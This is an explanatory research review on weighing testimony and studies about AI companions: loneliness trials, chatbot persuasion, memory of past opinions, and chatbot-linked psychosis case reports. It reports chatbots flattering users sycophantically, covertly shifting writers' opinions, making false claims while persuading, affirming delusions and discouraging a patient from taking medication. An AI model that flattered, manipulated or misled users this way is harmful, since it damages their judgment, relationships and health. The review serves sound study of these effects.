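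Guingrich and Graziano draw the stronger conclusion that people who want company humanize the chatbot, and that humanizing it increases its effect on their social lives. Their statistical model fits this sequence, but the study randomly assigned people only to use Replika or play word games, not to humanize the chatbot more or less. The model also uses the effect that participants reported, not a change in their answers to the separate questionnaire. Someone who enjoyed the chats could have come to see Replika as more human and to think it was helping, without either belief causing the other.

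They also checked the common worry that vulnerable people are affected most. They classed 31 of the 78 Replika users as more vulnerable, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. Those users did not report larger effects than the rest, but this is only weak reassurance because the groups were so small.

### Heavy use as cause or symptom

People who quit AI companions often say that long hours of chatting made them lonelier. Many news reports have cited a trial by Fang and colleagues in support, but the trial can't establish that claim, and its main findings have changed.

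The researchers randomly assigned each of their 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to a personal, impersonal or open-ended topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, and that this advantage faded with heavy use. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of either voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. In 2026, 404 Media was still quoting the first version, so it is worth checking which version an article's results come from.

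Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This finding is a correlation, even though the trial was randomized, because researchers randomly assigned how people talked to ChatGPT and about what, but participants decided how long to talk. A participant who went through a breakup in the second week might talk to the chatbot for longer and also end the month lonelier, even if the conversations helped. Adjusting for her initial loneliness wouldn't solve the problem, because the breakup came later. Researchers could test whether longer use causes worse outcomes by randomly assigning people to ten minutes or two hours a day, but they didn't do so here.

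The first version also found that participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the change might have happened anyway. The students in Li's trial who wrote one sentence a day also became less lonely.

Studies that follow people for longer can at least show the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. In a panel study like this one, researchers question the same people repeatedly without assigning them to any treatment.

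The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. A journalist could therefore use the same data to report either that chatbots make people lonelier or that lonely people turn to chatbots.

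The second headline is safer because the link from loneliness to chatbot use appears with both measures. Folk told 404 Media that emotional isolation also predicted later use. This link also agrees with what many users say about how they started. The link from use to loneliness appears only with the single question, which may pick up short-term changes that the broader, more stable measure misses, or may just be noisier. Folk called the effects small and warned against describing them as a "spiral", since something else in people's lives could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. He and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory, meaning they were looking for patterns, not testing a prediction fixed in advance.

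*Living with AI Companions* linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. It has the advantage of studying Character.AI users who had chosen their companions. But most of them did not answer the second survey, and those who stayed with the app may have had different lives from those who left, so the cause of the lower well-being is uncertain. The same uncertainty about causes applies to the 2025 *Rise of AI Companions*.

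Together, the panels make it reasonable to worry about heavy use, but they give a developer little basis for telling a particular heavy user that the chatbot is causing her loneliness.

### What a few hours with an assigned chatbot can't show

Researchers chose the AI for participants in these trials, and most people given an AI companion don't become attached to it. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. This is evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion app gets hooked. It also means that the trial's average result mostly describes people who would never have become regular users.

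An average effect can hide a benefit to some users. Suppose that Replika reduced loneliness by half a standard deviation among the 22% who took to it and did nothing for the rest. The average effect would be 0.11 standard deviations, far too small for a trial of 155 people to detect reliably. The trial would probably find no effect even though the satisfied users were right that Replika had helped them.

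Whether people choose their AI companion also affects what they have at stake. Vera customized Teddy and fell in love with him over months, whereas Li's students received the same Sam as everyone else in their group. Users who are assigned a companion have no romance to defend, which makes their reports more trustworthy in one respect, but they can say little about what a chosen partner means to someone.

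The amount of contact also differs. At 56 hours a week, Ayrin would have passed the total conversation time of Kirk's or Fang's typical participant in less than half a day. A four-week trial covers roughly the period in which novelty wears off, so it can't show whether someone who has had a companion for three years has lost the habit of calling friends or has become confident enough to make new ones.

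Averages also hide rare harms. If an AI made 1% of its users worse by a full standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error of even Kirk and colleagues' trial. They gave participants a button for reporting harm, and people used it only for technical problems. But if none of 1,996 people suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which is below that limit. In a given week, a random group of 1,996 users would contain one or two such people on average, and about a quarter of such groups would contain none. For harms of this kind, case reports remain the better source, though they can't show that the chatbot was responsible.

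A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group does. In Li's trial, students in that group could text a fellow first-year student who had agreed to reply. Someone awake and alone at 2 a.m. may have no such person, so her realistic alternative to a chatbot could be no conversation at all. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior researcher, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The trial doesn't settle whether they are, because most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with.

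The models in the trials are old. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 was far smaller than the leading systems even when Kirk and colleagues used it. People might bond more strongly with a more capable model, or less strongly with a more reserved one. Kirk and colleagues' results should stay relevant longer than most, because they tested a range of warmth and not just one product. They also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. A developer could learn little about where such a trend leads from a trial of one 2024 chatbot.

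Most outcomes in these trials are also self-reports, and a month of discussing feelings with a chatbot could change how people describe them. The goodbye test avoids this problem, and researchers could use more measures like it, such as how often participants phone a friend.

### Where accounts and controlled studies meet

The table compares common claims in users' accounts with the controlled studies and panels. "Do not meet" means the studies did not test the claim, so their results are no reason to reject it.

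| Claim in users' accounts | What the studies found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI makes me feel better | Mood improved after conversations, though the advantage of warm models faded over a month | Agree |
| I turned to AI because I was lonely | Folk and Dunn found that feeling isolated or less connected predicted later use | Agree |
| Losing an AI hurts | Distress rose as access ended, and 44% of Kirk and colleagues' participants chose to say goodbye | Agree, but the trial's losses were mild |
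| I want it more but enjoy it less | Warm models made this pattern about 4 percentage points more common | Agree that it happens; the trial did not test for addiction |
| AI companions cure loneliness | A chatbot did no better than a daily sentence in a journal, and Replika no better than word games | Conflict as a claim about the average user |
| It improved my relationships | People who humanized Replika said so more often, but did not score higher on social health | Conflict, in one small trial |
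| Its memory is what made the bond | Giving a model memory had little effect over four weeks | Conflict for new users; do not meet for people who lose a shared history |
| Heavy use made me lonelier | Heavy users often fared worse, but nobody assigned the hours by chance | Do not meet |
| My companion of several years has been good for me | No trial lasted longer than four weeks or used partners people had chosen | Do not meet |
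| A chatbot drove someone into a crisis | The trials were too small and too short to detect rare harm reliably | Do not meet |

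## Comparing reports of persuasion with measured opinion change

Persuasion is harder to establish from testimony than attachment. Someone grieving for a lost AI companion only has to notice that she is sad, but to report that a chatbot changed her mind about immigration, she has to know what she used to think, what she thinks now, and what made the difference. Her earlier opinion is the hardest of these to report, because once it has changed she can't recover it by introspection and has to infer what it probably was.

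### Misremembering old opinions

In *Testing the Self-Perception Explanation of Dissonance Phenomena* (1970), Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. When the students later tried to recall what they had originally thought, their answers closely matched their current opinions. The order of the questions may explain part of this, since someone who has just stated an opinion may want the next answer to agree with it.

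*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a similar result from 1973. High school students discussed bussing for racial integration in groups where everyone agreed except one member the researchers had planted to argue the other side. The students tended to move toward the planted member's view. Afterward, their memories of their original opinions were closer to their new opinions than to what they had first reported.

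Wolfe and Williams also measured the size of the error. Early in a semester, students rated how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to 11 weeks later, 128 students who had given strong answers, for or against, read a text of about 1,900 words that argued one side. They then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first answer. On a nine-point scale where 1 was the strongest form of a student's original view, those who read the opposing text moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02, but recalled starting at 3.58. They therefore remembered moving 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual 1.79. A second experiment with 117 students gave nearly the same figures.

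Persuasion can explain only part of the error. Students who read a text supporting their own view also remembered their first answer as about 0.4 points milder than it was, though the error was three times as large among those who read the opposing text. How well students remembered the text made no detectable difference to how well they remembered their old belief.

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from the current one and asking whether it is likely to have changed. They usually assume it hasn't, which can lead them to underestimate change. When they expect a change, though, they can overestimate it. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, found that students who had taken an ineffective study-skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. A user who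 expects AI to make her more open-minded could likewise remember herself as more closed-minded than she was.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used the choice-blindness method to mislead people about their earlier answers to political questions. These false beliefs, and the reasons people invented to support them, led to lasting changes in their political attitudes. An interviewer who wrongly tells a user that her views have changed could therefore cause them to change.

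### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by recording the opinion in advance. The trials in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) show the usual procedure:

1. Participants read statements of a political opinion and rate how much they agree, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer randomly assigns each participant either to an AI that will argue for the opinion or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation.
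3. Participants in the first group exchange between two and ten rounds of messages with the AI. On average, they talked for nine minutes.
4. Everyone rates the same statements again.
5. Weeks later, the researchers contact participants and ask once more.

The researchers then compare the groups:

*Persuasive effect = average opinion afterward with persuasion − average opinion afterward without it*

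Because the result is an average, a ten-point effect could mean that everybody moved ten points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and nobody else moved. The average doesn't show that the conversation persuaded any particular person.

Opinion ratings are also self-reports, and participants who guess what the researchers hope to find might answer accordingly. Asking again months later helps, since people then have less reason to remember which answer seemed welcome. Some researchers also measure what people do.

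### Large effects that fade

In an influential early study, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2026 paper, Costello and other colleagues showed that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

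In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could influence voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, about 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and explained it in writing. The chatbot received the explanation and was randomly assigned to favor one of the candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot.

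Hackenburg's 2025 trials were much larger, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world champion debaters. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. It beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

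| Experiment | Persuader and audience | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 and believers in a conspiracy theory | Belief fell by about 20% | Nearly all of it after two months |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Pro-Harris chatbot and likely Trump voters | 3.9 points | About a third after more than a month, across the experiments |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19 models and UK adults | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
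| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Six models and online participants | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The last row matters most for testimony, because people usually describe a change of mind soon after it happens. Many people who could truthfully have said in the first week that AI had changed their minds had probably returned most of the way to their earlier views by the next year. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but it covered 2,782 people. An effect that lasts for months is also unlikely to be mere politeness toward the researchers. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

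In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either conversation.

AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it supplied. In the 2025 paper, telling models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In the 2026 paper, AI wrote 294 words per message and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

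An AI can give more information while being less accurate. When instructed to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell when they were given false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05. A user's report that her AI never misled her is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't.

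### Influence that people do not notice

Participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). People who use AI to help them write get no such notice. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had an assistant that the researchers had set to suggest sentences favoring one side. Afterward, 45% of people whose assistant favored social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone.

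Few participants noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of participants when the slant matched their view and to 30% when it opposed their view. About 34% of the first group thought the assistant had affected their argument, compared with about 20% of the second. If such reports tracked persuasion, one might expect the opposite pattern, since people who already agree have less room to change their opinion. However, the first group had accepted more suggestions, so they may have been reporting how much of the assistant's text they used.

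A weakness in the experiment illustrates the problem with memory. The researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task because they wanted to avoid committing them to a position. They asked afterward what participants had thought before the task, and the assistant had shifted those answers too.

In the second of two experiments, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

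*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people given an autocomplete assistant moved almost half a point toward its position on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, even the 30% or so who accepted none of its words shifted. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after the task, made no difference. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so these shifts may fade as the effects of conversations do.

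Warnings may work better when the AI argues openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. People can argue back against a chatbot they distrust, but a writer still has to read a suggestion she distrusts, and reading it may lead her to think about the Eighth Amendment instead of something else.

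### Flattery that looks like fairness

An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or endorses what they say at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), studied people seeking advice about conflicts with others, which in one experiment were real conflicts from their own lives. Those who got a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict than those who got a non-sycophantic one. Yet they trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

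The Transmitter reports that participants in such experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This may explain the descriptions, because an omission is hard to notice, particularly for someone who is angry with the person left out.

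*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) found the same pattern in politics. After short conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme opinions and felt more certain of them. They considered these chatbots unbiased, but considered chatbots that challenged them highly biased. A user's praise for a model's fairness may therefore partly reflect how often it agreed with her.

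Telling people about a distortion doesn't necessarily change what they prefer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. AI assistance made the writers seem more opinionated to readers, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers pointed them out.

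Ayrin is an exception, since Leo's constant agreement made her trust it less. She could compare it with months of earlier conversations, whereas participants in a short experiment are using the model for the first time. One case can't show that long-term users usually distrust flattery, but it gives researchers good reason to test whether the extra trust lasts for months.

### What accounts of persuasion add

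Experiments can show that a conversation changed opinions on average, but they reveal much less about how. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 1,291 sessions and on interviews with 19 people immediately after they had written with an opinionated assistant. Interviewer and participant watched a replay of the session that showed each suggestion as it appeared, so the interviews did not rely on memory alone.

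The interviews showed that reading and judging suggestions had become a large part of writing. Suggestions often arrived before participants had finished working out their own ideas, and they went on to develop the assistant's ideas instead. The logs support this account, since a topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for text that participants had accepted directly. Participants felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. They could therefore usefully describe what they did while missing its effect on what they said.

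Participants' accounts could also help explain why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. An interviewer could go through the transcript with a participant and ask what she thought as she read each claim. If most participants singled out one argument, that would favor the second explanation. Since people can be wrong about what persuaded them, researchers would then need to run the conversation with and without that argument. Outsiders can't do much of this with the existing conversations, because the researchers published only 24 transcripts as examples. They withheld the rest partly because the transcripts contain personal data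 and partly because others could use them to train more persuasive models.

Participants' own words can also show what kind of trust they have in a chatbot. Someone who calls it "objective" is probably treating it as a referee, while someone who says it understands her is treating it as a friend. Both may give it the same trust score on a questionnaire, but a developer would need a different remedy for each. Showing the other side of a dispute might help the first person but might only feel like a betrayal to the second.

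The largest gap in the experiments is that they don't cover long relationships. Hackenburg's participants were paid, had no history with their persuader, and typically talked for 14 minutes about one public policy. An AI companion talks to its user every day, often about her family, and may have heard her worries for a year. The 2026 researchers acknowledge that relationships can make messages unusually effective and that nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations compound. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, which gives some reason for concern. The finding that personal tailoring adds little may not apply to companions, because the models in those trials knew only a few facts about each person.

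For now, evidence about such influence comes mostly from individual cases, such as the Chinese user who kept paying after her digital husband asked her to think of GPT-4o's successor as their child. A survey on immigration policy would not have revealed that argument, because it depended on a marriage they had been acting out and would have meant nothing to a stranger.

### Two inferences from testimony

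People can honestly say that an AI did not persuade them even when it affected their opinion, because they often use "persuaded" to mean that they changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 40 on a 100-point agreement scale still disagrees. In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. The other 52% had not changed sides, but some of them had probably moved toward supporting it. Someone flattered by a chatbot may also be right that her opinion of a quarrel with her sister did not change, even though she is now more certain of it and less inclined to apologize.

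Some invented numbers show how little a denial reveals. Suppose that a slanted writing assistant shifted half of its users. Suppose also that 70% of those it shifted deny any influence, as do 85% of the rest:

| Statement | Would say it if shifted | Would say it if not shifted | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a shift, after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It didn't influence me" | 70% | 85% | 0.82 | 45% |
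| "It changed my mind" | 30% | 15% | 2 | 67% |

The denial of persuasion lowers the estimated chance that the speaker's opinion shifted only from 50% to 45%, because most people would deny being persuaded whether or not their opinion had shifted. The admission is more informative, but there is still a one in three chance that the speaker is wrong.

People who say a chatbot changed their mind can be wrong in several ways. They may have held much the same opinion all along and misremember the old one, as the students on the study-skills course misremembered their skills. They may have changed their mind because of a friend or the news, and credit the chatbot because they put the new opinion into words while talking to it. Or they may have gone to the chatbot because they had already started to doubt their old view.

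A reader can check some of this if the speaker kept records. An old message in which she argued the opposite would establish her earlier opinion without relying on her memory, and the chat log would show whether she was already wavering when the conversation began. If she held her old view firmly that morning, raised a specific objection, got an answer to it and wrote to a friend that evening to say she had been wrong, the chatbot very probably changed her mind. Records could also be used to challenge a denial, since a man who says that his AI companion has no influence on his politics may have forgotten what he wrote to it a year ago.

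## Inferring causes from cases and combining sources

A dated chat log and a message to a friend can show what changed one person's mind, even without a control group. Doctors also reason from single cases, because the first sign of a drug's side effect is often one patient who falls ill after taking it. The questions they ask about such a case are useful for chatbots too, although the answers are usually less clear.

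### The questions doctors ask about a drug

The *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* assigns points to the answers to these questions. A suspected drug gains two points if the reaction began after the patient took it, and loses one if it didn't. It gains one point if the patient improved after stopping the drug, and two if the reaction returned when the patient took it again. It loses one point if something else could have caused the reaction on its own, and gains two if nothing else could.

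Timing matters because a cause can't come after its effect. Stopping and restarting a drug also helps, because an illness that began on the day of the first tablet by coincidence probably wouldn't also clear up when the tablets stopped and return when they resumed. This reasoning works only if nothing else changes along with the drug, so doctors ask separately about other causes.

Sometimes a single case can prove a cause because the mechanism is so specific. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, give the example of a kidney stone that consists mostly of a drug. The stone could not have formed without the drug, so one well-documented patient is enough to prove that the drug can cause stones. If the drug is only a minor ingredient, it may have settled on an existing stone. Aronson and Hauben say that even after a definitive case, researchers need other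 data to estimate how large the risk is.

### A woman who looked for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of delusions during chatbot use. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and ADHD. She had never been psychotic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

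She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him, and it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later, a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

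Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred, and talked with it at length about a man she liked. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in the hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

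| Question | What happened | Support for the chatbot as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction follow exposure? | The delusions grew during a night of chatting | Some, but she had also gone without sleep |
| Did it stop after withdrawal? | It cleared within a week in the hospital | Little, because she also took antipsychotics and stopped the stimulant |
| Did it return with re-exposure? | It returned three months after the first episode | Little, because the stimulant and the sleep loss had returned too |
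| Could something else explain it? | Sleep loss, the stimulant, a mood disorder and a tendency toward magical thinking | Counts against it |
| Is there a specific mechanism? | The chatbot encouraged the belief in writing | The best evidence, but for the first episode only |

Applied mechanically, the Naranjo scale would give the chatbot two points for timing, one for withdrawal and two for re-exposure, and subtract one for other causes. Doctors conventionally read a total of four as a "possible" cause, one point short of "probable". But this scoring doesn't account for Ms. A's doctors changing everything at once. A more careful reader would answer "don't know" to withdrawal and re-exposure, which leaves one point. The scale was also designed for drugs, so both totals are useful mainly for checking which answers most affect the score.

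The second episode is the hardest to blame on the chatbot. Ms. A used ChatGPT for weeks without becoming psychotic, and relapsed after a period of poor sleep. By then it was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions developed largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they argue that in the first episode it helped the delusions to form, unlike a television in someone's delusion, which is only a passive object.

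That seems right as a claim about what she came to believe that night. It is much less certain that she would have stayed well without the chatbot. She had presumably lost sleep on call before while taking the stimulant, without becoming psychotic. If so, that would be some evidence that the chatbot mattered, but the case report doesn't record this history. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

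Sleep loss and the chatbot may also be joint causes rather than rival explanations. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and a chatbot's flattery and errors work together. If so, the sleepless night and the chatbot could each have been harmless alone. A developer could then prevent some episodes by changing the chatbot, even though most people who use it would never have one.

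### What chat logs add

Ms. A's log shows who introduced each idea. She suggested that her brother had left something behind, and she told the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot first warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. Then it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Someone recalling that night could easily forget the warning, or her own part in steering the conversation. Critics and defenders of the company could each support their case by quoting only part of the log.

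Logs can also establish that a chatbot affirmed someone's delusion without establishing that it caused their illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been perfected, and ChatGPT told him he had a "billion-pound brain". The doctors consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

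But in the emergency department he turned down olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him. The transcript confirms that ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it. This is fairly good evidence that the chatbot affected one medical decision, whatever made him ill. However, he agreed to take olanzapine after admission but refused it again weeks later, when his care plan restricted chatbot use, so he may simply have disliked the drug.

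Chat logs are dated, so they can show how long a belief took to develop. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, beginning three months before she went to the hospital. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had been ill for only a week, with a cold, a low fever and confusion that came and went, so her doctors had to investigate physical illness as well.

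A log also leaves things out. The man's transcript contains no request for such lavish support, but Shah and Morrin point out that he could have asked for it in a separate chat. After recovering, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor. This shows another reply was possible, although a fresh conversation lacks the long exchange that may have led ChatGPT to answer as it did. A log also can't show whether a user believed a reply when he read it. Even for a physical poison, doctors may need both kinds of record. In an earlier case that both reports cite, a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors can test the blood for bromide, but they would need the log to confirm that the chatbot suggested it.

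### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists face a similar problem when they try to explain a single war or election. They use process tracing, in which they check an explanation against details within the case. In *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories* (1997), Stephen Van Evera sorted these checks by how certain the evidence would be to appear if the explanation were true, and by how hard it would be to account for the evidence in any other way.

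A true explanation will almost certainly pass a hoop test, but a false one may pass too. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the killing is innocent, but being in the state doesn't make him guilty. Similarly, a chatbot can't have started someone's psychosis unless the person was using it before becoming ill. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already finding coded messages in online media when he entered treatment. His long evenings with an AI came to notice weeks later. The claim that the AI started his psychosis therefore fails, unless he had been using it heavily before anyone noticed. The timing doesn't rule out that it helped keep his delusions going. Ms. A's case passes the test easily, but so would the case of anyone who happened to be using a chatbot when they fell ill.

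A smoking gun is evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false, such as a gun still smoking in a suspect's hand. Most guilty people are never seen with one, so its absence proves little. In Shah and Morrin's case, ChatGPT insisted that the man was using technology as a mirror, and he told the doctors the same thing. If the phrase first appeared in the chatbot's replies, his repeating it is hard to explain unless the chatbot had shaped how he understood his experience. If he had used the phrase first, or had picked it up elsewhere, his repeating it would be much weaker evidence. Collier (2011) makes the general point in *Understanding Process Tracing* that the same clue can be a smoking gun or merely suggestive, depending on what the investigator assumes.

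Both tests are extreme cases of the likelihood ratio, as some invented figures show:

| Test | Evidence appears if the claim is true | Evidence appears if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |

Finding that a man used a chatbot before he fell ill hardly changes the odds, but finding that he didn't cuts them to a twentieth. Finding the distinctive phrase raises the odds a lot, while not finding it hardly changes them. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends treating the two properties as matters of degree, and these ratios are a way to do so.

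People often disagree about how certain a piece of evidence was to appear if a claim were true. Van Evera describes historians who reject a conspiracy theory because no diary mentions the plot, and believers who reply that good conspirators leave no records. The same dispute arises when a user's log doesn't show the chatbot encouraging him. The absence damages the claim that it did so if the log is complete, but means little if he had several accounts.

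### Product changes as natural experiments

When a company changes a companion for all its users at once, researchers can study more than one case. Such a change can be a natural experiment, in which an event the researchers did not arrange changes people's circumstances somewhat as an experimenter would. For example, Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Users didn't choose the date, so their distress can't have caused the change, whereas a lonely person's distress might well cause her to download the app.

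De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. The forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before February 3, and about 141 negative and 60 positive afterward. Of the emotions the software looked for, joy was one of the most common before the update. Sadness was the most common after it, but not by a statistically significant margin over anger, fear or surprise.

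Moods on a forum might change every February, so the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022:

*Change linked to the event = 11 − (−1) = 12 percentage points*

This method is called difference-in-differences. The researchers also looked at a June 2023 Replika update, after which the share of negative posts fell by 4 percentage points, so the February reaction wasn't one that every update produces.

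Removing the feature very likely caused the wave of unhappy posts. It is less clear how unhappy the removal made users. The number of posts rose from about 93 a day to about 374, and upset people had more reason to write than contented ones, so the share of negative posts could have risen even if most users barely noticed. Fewer than 4,000 people wrote these posts, while Replika had about 2.5 million active users. Comparing with 2022 doesn't correct for this, because nothing in 2022 gave upset users a reason to speak up.

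A negative post might also express a customer's anger at losing something he had paid for, rather than grief. De Freitas and colleagues have some evidence on this from a survey in which 120 Replika users imagined losing various things. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favorite app as by losing their Replika (75 out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than any other nonliving thing in the survey, though less than they would mourn a pet (75). The users were only imagining these losses, and the researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with help from its chief executive, so the sample probably favors devoted users.

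In late March 2023, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions, which was like withdrawing a suspected drug. If the same users' distress fell soon afterward, the case that the earlier change had caused it would be stronger. The posts in this analysis end in February, so they can't show whether this happened.

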